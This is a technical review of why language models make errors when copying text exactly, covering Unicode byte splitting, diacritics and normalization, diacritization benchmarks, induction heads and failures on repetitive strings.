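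These marks distinguish words. *Yo-ByT5* (Gali and Muhammad, 2026) gives the example of *igba*, which has four readings: *igbá* (calabash), *ìgbà* (time), *ìgbá* (garden egg) and *igba* (two hundred). The letters à (C3 A0) and á (C3 A1) differ only in their last byte, so one wrong byte turns "time" into "garden egg". If both marks are lost, "time" becomes "two hundred".

Emoji can change in the same way. The thumbs-up with a medium skin tone, 👍🏽, is the ordinary thumbs-up followed by a code point for the skin tone:

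| Copy of 👍🏽 | Bytes | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 👍🏽 | F0 9F 91 8D F0 9F 8F BD | nothing |
| 👍 | F0 9F 91 8D | the skin tone is missing |
| 👍🏾 | F0 9F 91 8D F0 9F 8F BE | the skin tone is darker |

Other emoji depend on an invisible code point called the zero-width joiner (U+200D). The woman astronaut 👩‍🚀 is a woman, a joiner and a rocket. Without the joiner, it appears as a woman next to a rocket. A flag is a pair of special letters, such as F and R for France. Changing the last byte of the R from B7 to AE makes it an I, which produces the flag of Finland.

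How often models make these mistakes is unknown.

### Copies that look identical

The two encodings of é, C3 A9 and 65 CC 81, look the same on screen, but standard comparisons in C and Python treat them as different (Gorman and Pinter, 2025, *Døñ’t Tòůčḥ Mý Dïąçŗıtīcs*).

Unicode defines two main forms of normalization, which removes such differences. NFD splits every character into its base letter and marks and puts the marks in a fixed order. NFC does the same, then joins letters and marks again wherever Unicode allows it. For é, NFD gives 65 CC 81 and NFC gives C3 A9. The Yoruba letter ọ̀ has four equivalent spellings:

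| Code points | Bytes | Form |
|---|---|---|
| ọ, grave accent | E1 BB 8D CC 80 | NFC |
| o, dot below, grave accent | 6F CC A3 CC 80 | NFD |
| o, grave accent, dot below | 6F CC 80 CC A3 | neither |
| ò, dot below | C3 B2 CC A3 | neither |

A tester can compare a copy with its source twice, first as raw bytes and then after converting both to Unicode's NFC form. If only the second comparison matches, the texts are equivalent and differ only in encoding.

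NFKC and NFKD are unsuitable for this test because they also replace characters with others that only resemble them. Both turn 10² into 102, so a copy that lost the superscript would pass.

Normalization can prevent an exact copy. Some Hindi letters carry a dot called a nuqta, and ड़ can be either one code point (E0 A5 9C in UTF-8) or two (E0 A4 A1 E0 A4 BC). All four Unicode normalization forms produce the longer version because Unicode excludes this pair from joining, although Gorman and Pinter describe NFKC as joining the letter and the dot. If software normalizes a prompt that contains the short version, the model never receives the original bytes. The two versions reach the model as different tokens only if nothing normalizes them first.

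Mixed encodings are common even in professionally edited data. Gorman and Pinter trained a grammar parser on a Hindi collection that contained both versions of such letters. Normalizing the text raised the share of words it parsed correctly from 87.09% to 87.38%. Gali and Muhammad found that 3.56% of the dots in a Yoruba test set used non-standard code points. They also normalized the text but still had to correct these dots separately, so the wrong code points were presumably look-alikes that Unicode does not treat as equivalent. Without the correction, a model could have been marked wrong for writing the right letter.

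### Marks removed before the model receives the text

Some software deletes diacritics on purpose. Gorman and Pinter describe the usual method, which converts text to NFD and then removes every code point that Unicode classes as a "nonspacing mark". This turns *café* into *cafe*. A model that receives *cafe* can restore the accent only from what it learned in training, so a missing accent in its output is not a copying error.

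The method treats similar-looking letters differently. Unicode does not split the Polish ł or the Danish ø into a letter and a mark, so the method leaves both unchanged. In Devanagari, the sign that silences a vowel and some vowel signs count as nonspacing marks, but other vowel signs do not. The opening of the *Rigveda*, अग्निमीळे (*agnimīḷe*), would become अगनिमीळ (*aganimīḷa*).

Gorman and Pinter name several models whose training text lost accents or other characters. One is GreekBERT, a model for Greek, in which the position of an accent distinguishes νόμος ("law") from νομός ("county"). Another is mT5, a multilingual model from Google whose vocabulary lacks the zero-width joiner. Marathi and Sinhala need this character, and they suspect that excessive text cleaning removed it. Removing the joiner would also break up the astronaut emoji.

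Keeping accents can be worse than stripping them if a model's vocabulary has no accented letters. *mxbai-embed-large thinks “Hokkaidō” and “Éire” are the same word* (2026), a page from a personal research project, describes this problem in an embedding model, which turns text into vectors for search. The model's original tokenizer strips accents, but a version converted for the program Ollama did not. It replaced each accented word with the marker for unknown text, so *Hokkaidō* and *Éire* received identical vectors. This was a software error, and the model does not generate text, but a chat model with the same fault could not copy either word.

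### Arabic with more marks and more tokens

Written Arabic normally omits short vowels. Children's books and religious texts add them as marks above and below the letters, which greatly increases the number of tokens. Inoue, Alhafni and colleagues tested whether this makes models less accurate in *Do Diacritics Matter?* (2026). They gave nine models about 18,500 multiple-choice questions from three sets, each in three versions: without marks, with the few marks in the original, and with marks on nearly every word.

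Removing the original marks lowered average accuracy only from 62.8% to 62.7%, but adding marks everywhere lowered it to 56.2%. The table compares the original and fully marked questions. The token counts come from a separate collection of Arabic text.

| Model | Tokens per word, no marks | Tokens per word, all marks | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, all marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 1.4 | 4.0 | 63.6% | 58.9% |
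| AceGPT-v2 8B | 2.6 | 5.8 | 53.9% | 46.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.6 | 5.8 | 58.4% | 46.0% |
| GPT-4o | 2.4 | 6.3 | 87.2% | 86.5% |
| Fanar 9B | 2.4 | 6.7 | 65.2% | 58.6% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 2.2 | 7.8 | 59.9% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.4 | 7.8 | 60.7% | 57.7% |
| Jais 13B | 1.9 | 9.3 | 60.1% | 47.6% |
| Jais 2 8B | 1.9 | 10.1 | 56.4% | 50.4% |

Every model lost accuracy, but the losses do not follow the token counts. Llama 3.1 and AceGPT-v2 have identical counts, yet Llama 3.1 lost 12.4 percentage points and AceGPT-v2 lost 7.5. Jais 2 uses more tokens than Jais but lost about half as much. Qwen3 uses more tokens than Llama 3.1 but lost only 3.0 points.

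The Jais tokenizers lack tokens for most of the marks and split those marks into single bytes. If splitting were the main problem, both Jais models should have done worst. Another possible cause is that the models have seen little fully marked Arabic, which is rare in ordinary text. Some of the loss may also come from mistakes in the questions, because the program that added the marks gets only 88.9% of words right.

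Multiple-choice questions test understanding, so these results do not show whether the models could have copied the marks.

### Base letters that should have stayed the same

Diacritization comes closer to copying. The model receives text without marks and has to return the same letters with the correct marks. Choosing the marks requires recall, but the letters are already in the prompt, so any change to a letter is a copying error. However, the instruction to edit the text may make such changes more likely.

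*Are LLMs Good Text Diacritizers?* (Toyin, Magdy and Aldarmaki, 2026) compared 12 general language models with four specialized ones at adding diacritics to Arabic and Yoruba text. Many of the general models did better than the specialized ones, but the smaller general models hallucinated text with no basis in the input. Further training on a small dataset reduced these hallucinations in Yoruba.

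Gali and Muhammad directly measured changes to the base text by running seven models on 3,330 Yoruba sentences. They matched each output word with the correct one, ignoring diacritics, and separated diacritic errors from words that the model had replaced, dropped or added.

| Model | Type | Share of errors that altered the base text |
|---|---|---|
| Yo-ByT5 | specialized, reads bytes | 0.84% |
| gpt-oss:120b | general language model | 22.91% |
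| mT5-base | specialized, ordinary tokens | 26.42% |
| ByT5-small menyo | specialized, reads bytes | 59.79% |

The percentages are shares of each model's errors. Multiplying them by the model's word error rate gives the share of all words that it altered, which is roughly 8 in 100 for gpt-oss:120b and about 1 in 800 for Yo-ByT5.

The two byte models have the same architecture and size, and both write ọ̀ as five bytes. Yo-ByT5 almost never altered the base text, while ByT5-small menyo often did, so the difference must come from their training. A model can evidently handle characters split into bytes if its training is good enough.

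Split characters in the input cannot explain the altered letters either, because Yoruba without its marks uses plain Latin letters, which take one byte each. The output did contain split characters, which may have made it harder for a model to track its position in the text.

The general model, gpt-oss:120b, kept the base text intact in 53.4% of sentences shorter than 60 characters but in only 3.0% of those with 240 or more. A constant error rate would produce a similar decline, so the model didn't necessarily make errors at a higher rate in long sentences. If each stretch of 50 characters has a 53.4% chance of being copied intact, five in a row have a 4.3% chance (0.534⁵). The result comes from one run of one model with one prompt.

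Developers can prevent altered letters by having the model choose only the diacritics while ordinary software copies the letters. Olaverse's *diactag-1.0*, a 2026 model for ten languages, works this way. Its model card compares it with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 300 sentences per language. In Hausa, returning the input unchanged would have given an error rate of 2.4%, because most Hausa letters have no diacritics. Claude's rate was 35.1%. Excluding outputs that had changed the base letters lowered it to 1.8%, so nearly all the measured error came from those outputs.

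The 35.1% figure comes from the developer of a competing product and may exaggerate the damage. If a test compares texts position by position, one extra letter can make everything after it count as wrong. A similar problem may affect *Automatic Diacritization Models for a High-Population Low-Resource African Language (Yorùbá)* (Ayoola and Olukanmi, 2026), which reported that mT5-base got 34.85% of characters wrong but only 18.34% of words. Gali and Muhammad tested the same model on the same dataset and found 4.38% of characters and 14.47% of words wrong.

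Language models can also change the letters in Arabic names. *Proper Noun Diacritization for Arabic Wikipedia* (Bondok, Nassar and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o names without vowel marks, along with their English equivalents, and asked it to add the marks. Of 1,010 sampled answers, 740 were correct, 175 had errors only in the marks, and 95 (9.4%) had changed letters.

Many of the letter changes produced another acceptable spelling. For example, the model wrote ميشيجان for "Michigan" where the input had ميشيغان. It also added an *s* to the Arabic name for "Eco-Médias", apparently because the English version in the prompt had one. Bondok and colleagues consider most such answers plausible. They may be plausible transliterations, but they are still copying errors, because the instructions required the model to keep the spelling apart from a few grammatical changes, such as removing the Arabic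 word for "the".

### The same name in two scripts

Gopal, Pravin and colleagues (2026) tested the role of splitting more directly in *Same Entity, Different Script*, using names in Devanagari and Latin script. They collected 601 pairs of names from the database Wikidata. Each pair gave two names for one person, such as a birth name and a pseudonym, and both names had an established spelling in each script. They asked models to answer yes or no to whether the two names referred to the same person.

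Qwen2.5 7B answered correctly for 35.1% of the matching pairs when the question was in Marathi and both names were in Latin script, but for only 8.5% when both names were in Devanagari. In either script, it almost always rejected pairs that belonged to different people. Much of the failure was a bias towards "no". Adding a constant to the model's score for "yes" raised its average accuracy on matching and non-matching Devanagari pairs from 52.5% to 87.9%.

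Devanagari names averaged 16.5 tokens in this model and their Latin versions 5.7, so splitting looked like an obvious cause. Gopal and colleagues checked this in several ways:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Did names with a larger gap in token counts also have a larger gap in accuracy? | No. The correlation was 0.02 with English questions and 0.06 with Marathi ones, and neither was significant. |
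| Did those names gain more in the model's score for "yes" when they appeared in Latin script? | Slightly. The correlation was 0.15. |
| Could the model match a single name to its Latin version among 601 candidates? | In 41.0% of cases for names of up to ten tokens, and 16.8% for names of 21 or more. |
| Did automatic conversion to Latin letters help? | Not reliably, although it cut the average to between 7.7 and 10.4 tokens. |

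In the last test, accuracy with Marathi questions stayed between 52% and 55%, about the same as with Devanagari. Accuracy reached 71% with the usual Latin spellings. Always answering "no" would have scored 50%.

The automatic conversions rarely produced the spellings that people use. George Eliot, for example, became *jorja iliyata*, and at most 4.5% of the names came out exactly right. Because the test made the names unfamiliar while reducing the number of tokens, it cannot rule out some benefit from fewer tokens. It does show that fewer tokens were not enough, and that a familiar spelling mattered.

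The models only had to match names, not write them. A model might fail to match two Devanagari names for the same person and still copy both perfectly, because copying doesn't require identifying the person.

### Why a name might change

A name can change because the tokenizer split a character, because software normalized or stripped the text, or because the model preferred a more common spelling. The Polish city Łódź shows how the results would differ:

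| Cause | Likely copy of Łódź | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong last byte in a split character | Łódż | ź (C5 BA) became ż (C5 BC) |
| Conversion to NFD | Łódź | ó and ź each became a letter and a mark |
| Removal of nonspacing marks | Łodz | ó and ź lost their accents, but Ł survived |
| Preference for a common spelling | Lodz | all three letters became plain ones |

Splitting is a poor explanation for a missing accent in a name like this. Once a model has written C5, the first byte of ź, it can no longer write a plain z (7A) in that position. A model that drops the accent must therefore have chosen the wrong letter at the first byte. Splitting is a more plausible explanation where the mark has its own code point, as in ọ̀, because the model can write the letter, omit the mark and continue with the next letter.

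Normalization changes how an accent is encoded but cannot remove it. Stripping can remove accents, but it is easy to recognize because it removes the same marks every time. It also seems unlikely in current chat models. In the Arabic study, all nine tokenizers used more tokens when the text had more marks, so none had deleted them.

A preference for common spellings would fit the widest range of evidence. It can explain why models change plain letters as well as accents, and why GPT-4o replaced one accepted spelling of Michigan with another. *Automatic Correction of Writing Anomalies in Hausa Texts* (2025) reports that a model similarly replaced the Hausa name for Transnistria, *Pridnestrovie*, with a Macedonian form. According to *How Well Do LLMs Understand Tunisian Arabic?* (2025), models transliterating Tunisian Arabic tended to replace dialect words with standard Arabic or English forms.

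Training data can create this preference. *Neurograf v1* (2026) describes Romanian web text that leaves out marks, so *fată* ("a girl") and *fata* ("the girl") are spelled the same. Olaverse found that 89% of the Yoruba sentences in its training data belonged to a group with far too few marks, and that its model learned from these sentences to leave marks out. In such text, many words appear more often without marks than with the correct spelling.

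However, most of these examples come from tasks that asked the model to edit or convert text. *When Copying Is Hard* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence because it tested whether models could exactly reproduce passages from contracts, scientific articles and program code. A common error was replacing a token in the middle of a passage with a plausible but wrong one. In these cases, Qwen3 8B typically scored the correct token only slightly below the wrong one. A small preference learned in training could therefore be enough to change a copy, but the benchmark doesn't cover copying in multiple languages.

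No one appears to have published a direct test of how well models copy names with diacritics. Such a test could give a model Łódź, the more familiar Lodz and an invented name with the same accented letters, in similar sentences. If the model changed only Łódź, and always to Lodz, the likely cause would be a preference for the more common spelling. If it made as many mistakes on the invented name, which has no common spelling, the accented letters would be the more likely cause. Repeating the test with tokenizers that split those letters and others that keep them whole would show whether splitting contributes.

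## How a transformer finds the next token to copy

Before copying each token, a transformer has to find its place in the source text again. It can do this in two ways. Prefix matching compares the last few tokens of the copy with the source and continues from the place where they match. Positional retrieval tracks how far the copy has advanced and takes the token at the next position. Transformers trained to copy tend to learn prefix matching, which can fail when the same tokens occur in several places.

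### The induction circuit

The simplest form of prefix matching needs two attention heads in different layers, as *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes. Suppose the source is F K M P, the sign # marks its end, and the model has copied F and K so far:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | F | K | M | P | # | F | K |
| Token before it | none | F | K | M | P | # | F |

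The two heads find the next token as follows:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head looks from each position to the one before it and adds information about that token. Position 3 now holds M and a record that K came before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head starts from the last position, which holds K, and searches for positions that have K on record as the previous token. Only position 3 fits.
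3. The induction head passes on the token at position 3, which raises the score of M.

The model writes M, then repeats the same steps to write P and finally #, which marks the end of the copy. The first token has to be handled separately because the copy contains nothing to match yet.

A single layer is not enough to find the token to copy, because M and the second K share no information until the first head links M to the K before it (*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, 2025).

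According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, this circuit is sufficient in small two-layer models. Induction heads also matter in pretrained language models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) switched off every induction head in three models that were learning artificial token sequences from the prompt. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and the one with 3 billion did much worse than before. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect.

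### When the same tokens occur twice

Suppose the source is K A B C M A B D. The pair A B occurs twice, first before C and then before D.

| Tokens compared | Candidates after K A B (C is due) | Candidates after K A B C M A B (D is due) |
|---|---|---|
| Last one | C, D | C, D |
| Last two | C, D | C, D |
| Last three | C | D |

It takes three matching tokens to determine which letter comes next, because the two pairs are identical but K comes before the first and M before the second.

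The second choice is harder because the model attends to its own copy as well as the source. By the time it should write D, it has already written A B C, so a head that matches two tokens finds A B before C twice and before D once. If the head gives each match equal weight, the model writes C. It then writes M, A and B, reaches the same choice again, and keeps repeating those four letters without reaching D.

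Such ambiguities are common in ordinary text. Many different words can follow *the* or *San*, just as many different bytes can follow the partial token E0 A4 in Hindi.

### Matching five tokens

Matching more tokens resolves more of these cases. In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved that a two-layer transformer can match the last *n* tokens instead of one. For each source token, the first layer collects the *n* tokens before it. The second layer compares these with the last *n* tokens of the copy so far and retrieves the source token that follows the match.

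This method can fail only if the source contains the same sequence of *n* tokens twice. For a random string of *L* tokens from an alphabet of *D*, the probability of such a repeat is less than *L*² / *D*ⁿ. For 300 random letters from an alphabet of 26, this upper bound is about 20% when *n* = 4 and 0.8% when *n* = 5.

Jelassi and colleagues also tested what transformers learn in training, which the proof doesn't cover. They trained models with about 160 million parameters from scratch to copy random letters. They then gave their best model strings in which a sequence of letters occurred twice, usually followed by a different letter each time. Repeated sequences of up to four letters had little effect on accuracy, but it began to fall at five. On random strings, the model's accuracy also matched that of a perfect five-token matcher.

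The number five may not apply to transformers in general. In the tested model, six of the sixteen attention heads could attend only to a few recent tokens, and the longest window among them covered the current token and the five before it. A single layer needs exactly that window to match five tokens, so the result may reflect this design.

### Matching content or counting positions

Positional retrieval avoids the problem of duplicates, but it requires the model to count exactly. In *Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers*, Friedman, Panigrahi and Chen (2024) examined which method models tend to use. They trained eight-layer transformers from scratch to imitate ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that answers by rearranging the user's words. Each "word" was a single letter, and the training sets differed in how often letter sequences recurred.

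Models trained on text with little repetition did well on similar text and badly on repetitive text. Friedman and colleagues found that these models gave higher attention scores to a place with matching content than to the correct position once at least three tokens matched. A model trained on extremely repetitive text did badly on varied text. Training with a moderate amount of repetition worked best and produced the only model that still gave the correct position a higher score at the longest match tested.

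The training text therefore influences which method a transformer learns. However, Friedman and colleagues removed the usual position encoding from their models, which may have made counting harder to learn.

### Long runs of one letter

Repetition still causes copying errors in much larger models. *Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested four pretrained models, Qwen3.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, on strings of 30 to 3,000 characters. Some strings were random letters, some were made of blocks that each repeated one letter for about 100 characters on average, and some repeated one letter throughout. The models copied random strings almost perfectly but sometimes failed badly on the repetitive ones, writing far too much or stopping early.

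The hard part of copying 300 b's is knowing when to stop, because every letter is the same. Any few b's in the copy match almost every place in the source, so prefix matching can't show how many remain. One OpenAI tokenizer turns the 300 b's into 75 copies of the token bbbb, but the model still has to reproduce the right number of tokens.

When Guo and colleagues asked Qwen3.5 to copy 300 b's with its reasoning switched off, it once wrote 79,984 characters. The output limit was 20,000 tokens, so it probably wrote four-letter tokens until it reached the limit. In other cases it stopped too soon or returned nothing. In 250 tests of each kind, it gave 69 empty answers for strings of one repeated letter, 43 for strings with long blocks and none for random strings. Losing count would explain copies that are too long or too short, but the empty answers may have a different cause.

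### How a model can lose count

Guo and colleagues proved that a transformer cannot reliably copy long runs if its only information about position is a number added to each attention score, and that number stops changing beyond some distance. The proof also covers models with no position information.

The argument depends on rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and repeatedly adds 1 to a total. The total reaches 1,000 and stays there, because 1,001 rounds back to 1,000. Attention also adds up contributions from many tokens. After enough identical tokens, one more no longer changes the sum, and the scores for the next token stay the same. If the model correctly writes the last b, the scores are the same at the next step, so it writes another b. It continues until it runs out of space, and making the model wider does not prevent this.

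This is one way a model can lose count, but it does not explain what happened to Qwen3.5. The proof guarantees the failure only for runs of more than about 2ᵖ tokens per layer, where *p* is the number of bits in each stored number. With 16-bit numbers that is 65,536 tokens per layer, while 300 b's take up perhaps 75 tokens. The proof also does not cover models that use rotary position encoding (RoPE), as many large models do.

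### Delimiters as anchors

A model can keep count by measuring distances from a delimiter, such as a marker at the start of the source or of the copy, which Guo and colleagues call an anchor. For example, if the model has copied 299 letters of a 300-letter source, the next token is the one 300 steps after the start of the source. Once it has copied all 300, the same rule selects the end marker at position 301, and the model stops.

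The anchor is necessary because attention outputs a weighted average. If every token in the source is b, they all contribute the same vector, so shifting weight from one b to another doesn't change the average. A delimiter contributes a different vector, so it can provide a fixed point to measure from.

In the design that Guo and colleagues propose, a first-layer head attends to the delimiter and rotates the vector it receives by an angle that depends on the distance. A head with a period of 5 turns the vector by 72 degrees per step, so it returns to its starting angle after five steps. It thus records the remainder when the distance is divided by 5. Four heads with periods of 5, 7, 11 and 13 give each distance a short code:

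| Distance from the delimiter | Remainder for 5 | for 7 | for 11 | for 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 301 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 5,305 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

The Chinese remainder theorem guarantees that the code repeats only after 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 5,005 steps, which is why 300 and 5,305 have the same one. Guo and colleagues call this method position hashing. The second layer uses the codes to find the next token. If the copy has *c* tokens, it gives a token at distance *s* from its delimiter this score, before scaling:

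score = Σ over *q* = 5, 7, 11, 13 of [cos(2π(*s* − *c* − 1) / *q*) − 1]

At *s* = *c* + 1, all four cosines equal 1 and the score is zero. Every other distance within range has a negative score. Tokens in the copy cannot interfere because none of them is more than *c* steps from the copy's delimiter.

Guo and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer of this kind can copy every string up to a chosen length, however repetitive, and stop correctly. They then trained small models from scratch on strings of up to 2,000 letters. The rotation model had two layers, and the others had six. The table shows how often each made a perfect copy near the 2,000-letter limit, averaged over three training runs.

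| How the model receives position information | Random letters | Long blocks of one letter | One letter throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 0.0% | 4.9% |
| Sine and cosine waves added to the embeddings | 96.9% | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| Rotated queries and keys (RoPE) | 97.2% | 80.9% | 25.7% |
| Penalty that grows with distance (ALiBi) | 99.7% | 92.7% | 12.2% |
| Some heads limited to recent tokens (Hard-ALiBi) | 100% | 21.5% | 5.6% |
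| Rotated values and outputs (the new design) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The test supplied the correct preceding text for each prediction, so one mistake could not cause the next, but the standard models still failed. The RoPE result for a single letter is very uncertain because the three runs differed widely.

The new model also copied strings longer than any in its training. For lengths from 2,008 to 5,000 letters, its average accuracy was at least 98% on all three kinds of string. At 5,008 letters, just after the codes begin to repeat, accuracy on random strings dropped to 0.35%. This is strong evidence that the model had learned to use these codes to track its position in the string.

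A version that applied the same four periods to queries and keys never made a perfect copy at 2,000 letters. With a single repeated letter, it predicted every letter correctly but never the end marker. Guo and colleagues have not yet tested their design in a large language model.

### What pretraining changes

*Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) examines whether pretraining on large amounts of text overcomes the difficulty with repetition. It starts from a theory of which tasks a transformer can learn well enough to handle inputs longer than those in its training. The theory predicts success at copying if every token in the string is different, but not if tokens repeat.

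| Models | Test strings | All tokens different | Repeated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small models trained from scratch | longer than in training | accurate | inaccurate |
| GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, pretrained and then trained to copy | longer than in the copying practice | perfect | less accurate |
| Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion) and Qwen2.5 (7 and 32 billion), pretrained | up to 50 tokens | nearly perfect | nearly perfect |

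The last row is consistent with the theory, since large models see texts much longer than 50 tokens during pretraining. Veitsman and colleagues therefore tested the Llama and Qwen models on harder passages, each about 500 tokens of Lorem Ipsum, the imitation Latin that designers use as filler. They shuffled words and repeated some sentences, which created many ambiguous tokens, or tokens with more than one successor in the passage.

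Copying errors almost always began at an ambiguous token. One source passage ended in *tempora magnam* and a full stop, but *magnam* had also appeared earlier in the passage, followed by *velit*. The model wrote *velit neque* after *magnam*, then repeated the last five words of the source, as it would if it had matched the earlier *magnam*.

Some of this pattern would arise by chance, because ambiguous tokens made up nearly half of the distinct tokens in a passage. They probably made up more of the running text, since a token must occur at least twice to be ambiguous. Veitsman and colleagues also excluded copies whose length differed greatly from the original's, and they do not report an overall error rate.

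Ambiguous tokens alone are not enough to cause errors. Even the smaller Llama and Qwen models copied 500 passages of about the same length from recent research papers without mistakes. Those passages must also have contained many words that were followed by different words in different places. Their longer sequences were probably more distinctive than those in shuffled Latin, and their meaning may also have helped.

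Pretraining also makes models better at copying forwards than backwards, although the theory predicts no difference. Backward copying needs heads that retrieve the token before a match instead of the one after it. Veitsman and colleagues found that these heads were weaker than induction heads in pretrained models. Disabling the induction heads ruined forward copying but hardly affected backward copying, and disabling the backward heads had the opposite effect. Further training removed most of the difference in GPT-2, but the model still had difficulty with repeated tokens in longer strings.

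### Copying tokens and copying words

Large models can also copy a word through its meaning. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found two kinds of induction heads in four pretrained models with about seven billion parameters each (Llama 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Pythia). Token-level heads copy one token at a time, while concept-level heads copy a whole word.

To distinguish heads that copy only the next token from heads that carry information about a whole word, the researchers used words of several tokens, such as *waxwing*, which the tokenizer splits into w, ax and wing. They recorded a head's output just before the model copied the word, inserted it into a run on unrelated text, and measured the effect on the second token, ax. A head that copies only the next token should make w more likely. If its output also makes ax more likely one step later, the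 head probably carries information about the whole word. The effect on the second token was at least three times smaller with random tokens, which do not form a word.

The two kinds of head also attend to different tokens. When the model is about to copy *waxwing*, a token-level head attends to w, the next token to write. A concept-level head attends mainly to wing, because models tend to gather a word's meaning at its last token. Some heads do both.

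Feucht and colleagues then disabled the heads by replacing their outputs with average values. In Llama 2, the two groups affected different tasks:

| Task | Token-level heads disabled | Concept-level heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | fails | little change |
| Copying English words | little change | little change |
| Translating words, giving synonyms or antonyms | little change | accuracy falls |

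The model could still copy English words because either group of heads can copy them. The two groups were less clearly separated in other models. In OLMo 2, disabling the concept-level heads also made the model worse at copying random tokens. In Pythia, disabling the token-level heads also made the model worse at translating and at producing synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues have no firm explanation, but they suggest that the two groups may not have fully separated in Pythia, which had much less training than the others.

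With 32 token-level heads disabled, models began to paraphrase text they should have copied. Llama 2 changed "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and left out the phrase "not without pleasure". Llama 3 rewrote a short Python loop as a single expression with the same result. The other models also changed the code, but their versions behaved differently from the original.

Another experiment suggests that concept-level heads carry meaning separately from language. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of these heads while Llama 2 translated a Spanish word into Italian, then inserted them while it translated a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model tended to produce the Chinese translation of the Spanish word.

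Meaning also seems to help unaltered models copy. Jelassi and colleagues found that pretrained Pythia models copied ordinary text more accurately than the same text with its words shuffled. But meaning could also lead a model to change an unusual spelling. A head that carries the identity of the city Łódź may support *Lodz* just as well, leaving the token-level heads to preserve the accents. Feucht and colleagues did not test variant spellings, and they saw paraphrases only after disabling part of the model, so it is unknown how often such errors occur in normal use.

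## Do characters of several tokens make copying harder?

Splitting characters into bytes should, in theory, make them harder to copy. Characters of one script share their first bytes, so splitting them creates many repeated tokens, and prefix matching can fail when the same tokens occur in several places. But in the best test so far, a model that writes every Chinese character as separate bytes copied 12,126 characters about as accurately as the model it came from. The test used short lists without repeated characters, so it provides little evidence about ambiguous matches.

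### From split characters to copying errors

The argument has four steps:

1. A model copies one token at a time, so a character of three tokens takes three searches of the source instead of one.
2. Characters of one script share their first bytes, so the tokens for those bytes recur throughout the source.
3. If the model matches a fixed number of tokens, splitting makes the match cover less text, and more places in the source fit it.
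4. When several places fit, the model may copy from the wrong one.

Devanagari split into one byte per token shows how large the effect could be. Some real tokenizers come close to this. TinyLlama's splits nearly all Odia text into bytes, and the Odia Unicode block has the same layout as the Devanagari block.

Suppose the source has 300 characters, drawn at random from the 128 code points of the main Devanagari block, and the model matches the last five tokens, as the small transformer that Jelassi and colleagues trained seemed to do. Each character consists of the byte E0, then A4 or A5, then one of 64 final bytes. Just before a final byte, the last five tokens are the three bytes of the previous character and the first two of the current one. These tokens can form only 128 × 2 = 256 combinations, whereas five unrestricted bytes could form more than a trillion.

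| Next token | What the last five tokens cover | Possible values | False matches expected in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | the previous character and two bytes of the one before it | 16,384 | 0.02 |
| A4 or A5 | E0, the previous character and one byte of the one before it | 8,192 | 0.04 |
| a final byte | two bytes of the current character and the previous character | 256 | 1.2 |
| a whole character, if each is one token | the five previous characters | 128⁵, or about 34 billion | 0.00000001 |

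A false match before E0 causes no error, because every character begins with that byte. A false match before a final byte points to the wrong byte 63 times out of 64. A model that chose at random among the matching places would get about 40% of the final bytes wrong, even without counting matches in its own copy.

Real text would produce more false matches than random text, since some letters and words are much more common than others. The rest of the prompt can also produce false matches. An eight-letter name contains few, but in a 3,000-character Hindi document each final byte would have about twelve.

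False matches become much rarer if the tokenizer merges the first two bytes of each character, as OpenAI's cl100k_base usually does. The five tokens before a character's final byte then cover two whole characters and the start of a third. They have 32,768 possible values, so 300 characters contain about 0.01 false matches on average.

### How small risks add up

Splitting could also cause errors without any ambiguity, simply by giving the model more chances to make one. If each token has an independent probability *e* of being wrong, the probability of at least one error in *n* tokens is:

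1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ

For a name of eight Devanagari code points and an error rate of 0.1% per token, the result is 0.8% with whole-character tokens and 2.4% with single bytes. But this assumes that every byte is equally risky. If one byte in each character carries nearly all the risk, splitting hardly matters:

| Tokens in the name | Error rate per token | Chance of an error in the name |
|---|---|---|
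| 8 | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 24 | 0.1% | 2.4% |
| 24 | 0.1% for one byte per character, 0.001% for the other two | 0.8% |

Measurements of byte models fit the last row best. *Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trained models with one billion parameters on bytes and on ordinary tokens. The byte model gave the correct next byte a probability above 93% for more than half of the text, and below about 6% for 7% of the bytes. These hard cases were concentrated near the boundaries of words or similar units.

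Wang and colleagues also used a smaller model to predict several tokens ahead, and counted how many of its predictions the large model would accept before rejecting one. The average was 9.5 tokens for the byte models and 2.8 for the ordinary ones, which is about 9.5 bytes of text in both cases. If every token had been equally likely to be rejected, the byte models would have covered less text before a rejection.

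These figures measure how well models predict new text, not how well they copy. The same pattern seems to hold for Chinese. Zhang and colleagues, who converted Qwen3.8 to bytes, describe the continuation bytes within a Chinese character as nearly deterministic. The lead byte alone cannot explain this, because E6, for example, begins 4,096 characters. The model must largely have determined the character before writing its first byte.

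Random sampling is an exception, since each extra token is another chance to draw an unlikely byte.

### Does every token need a new search?

Once a model has identified the character to copy, it may not have to search the source again for each of that character's bytes. Wang and colleagues looked for this by recording their byte model's attention while it copied short strings of English words. In the middle layers, several consecutive bytes of the copy attended to the same few places in the source, mostly near the ends of words. This happened even when the strings contained no spaces, so the model was not just using spaces as markers.

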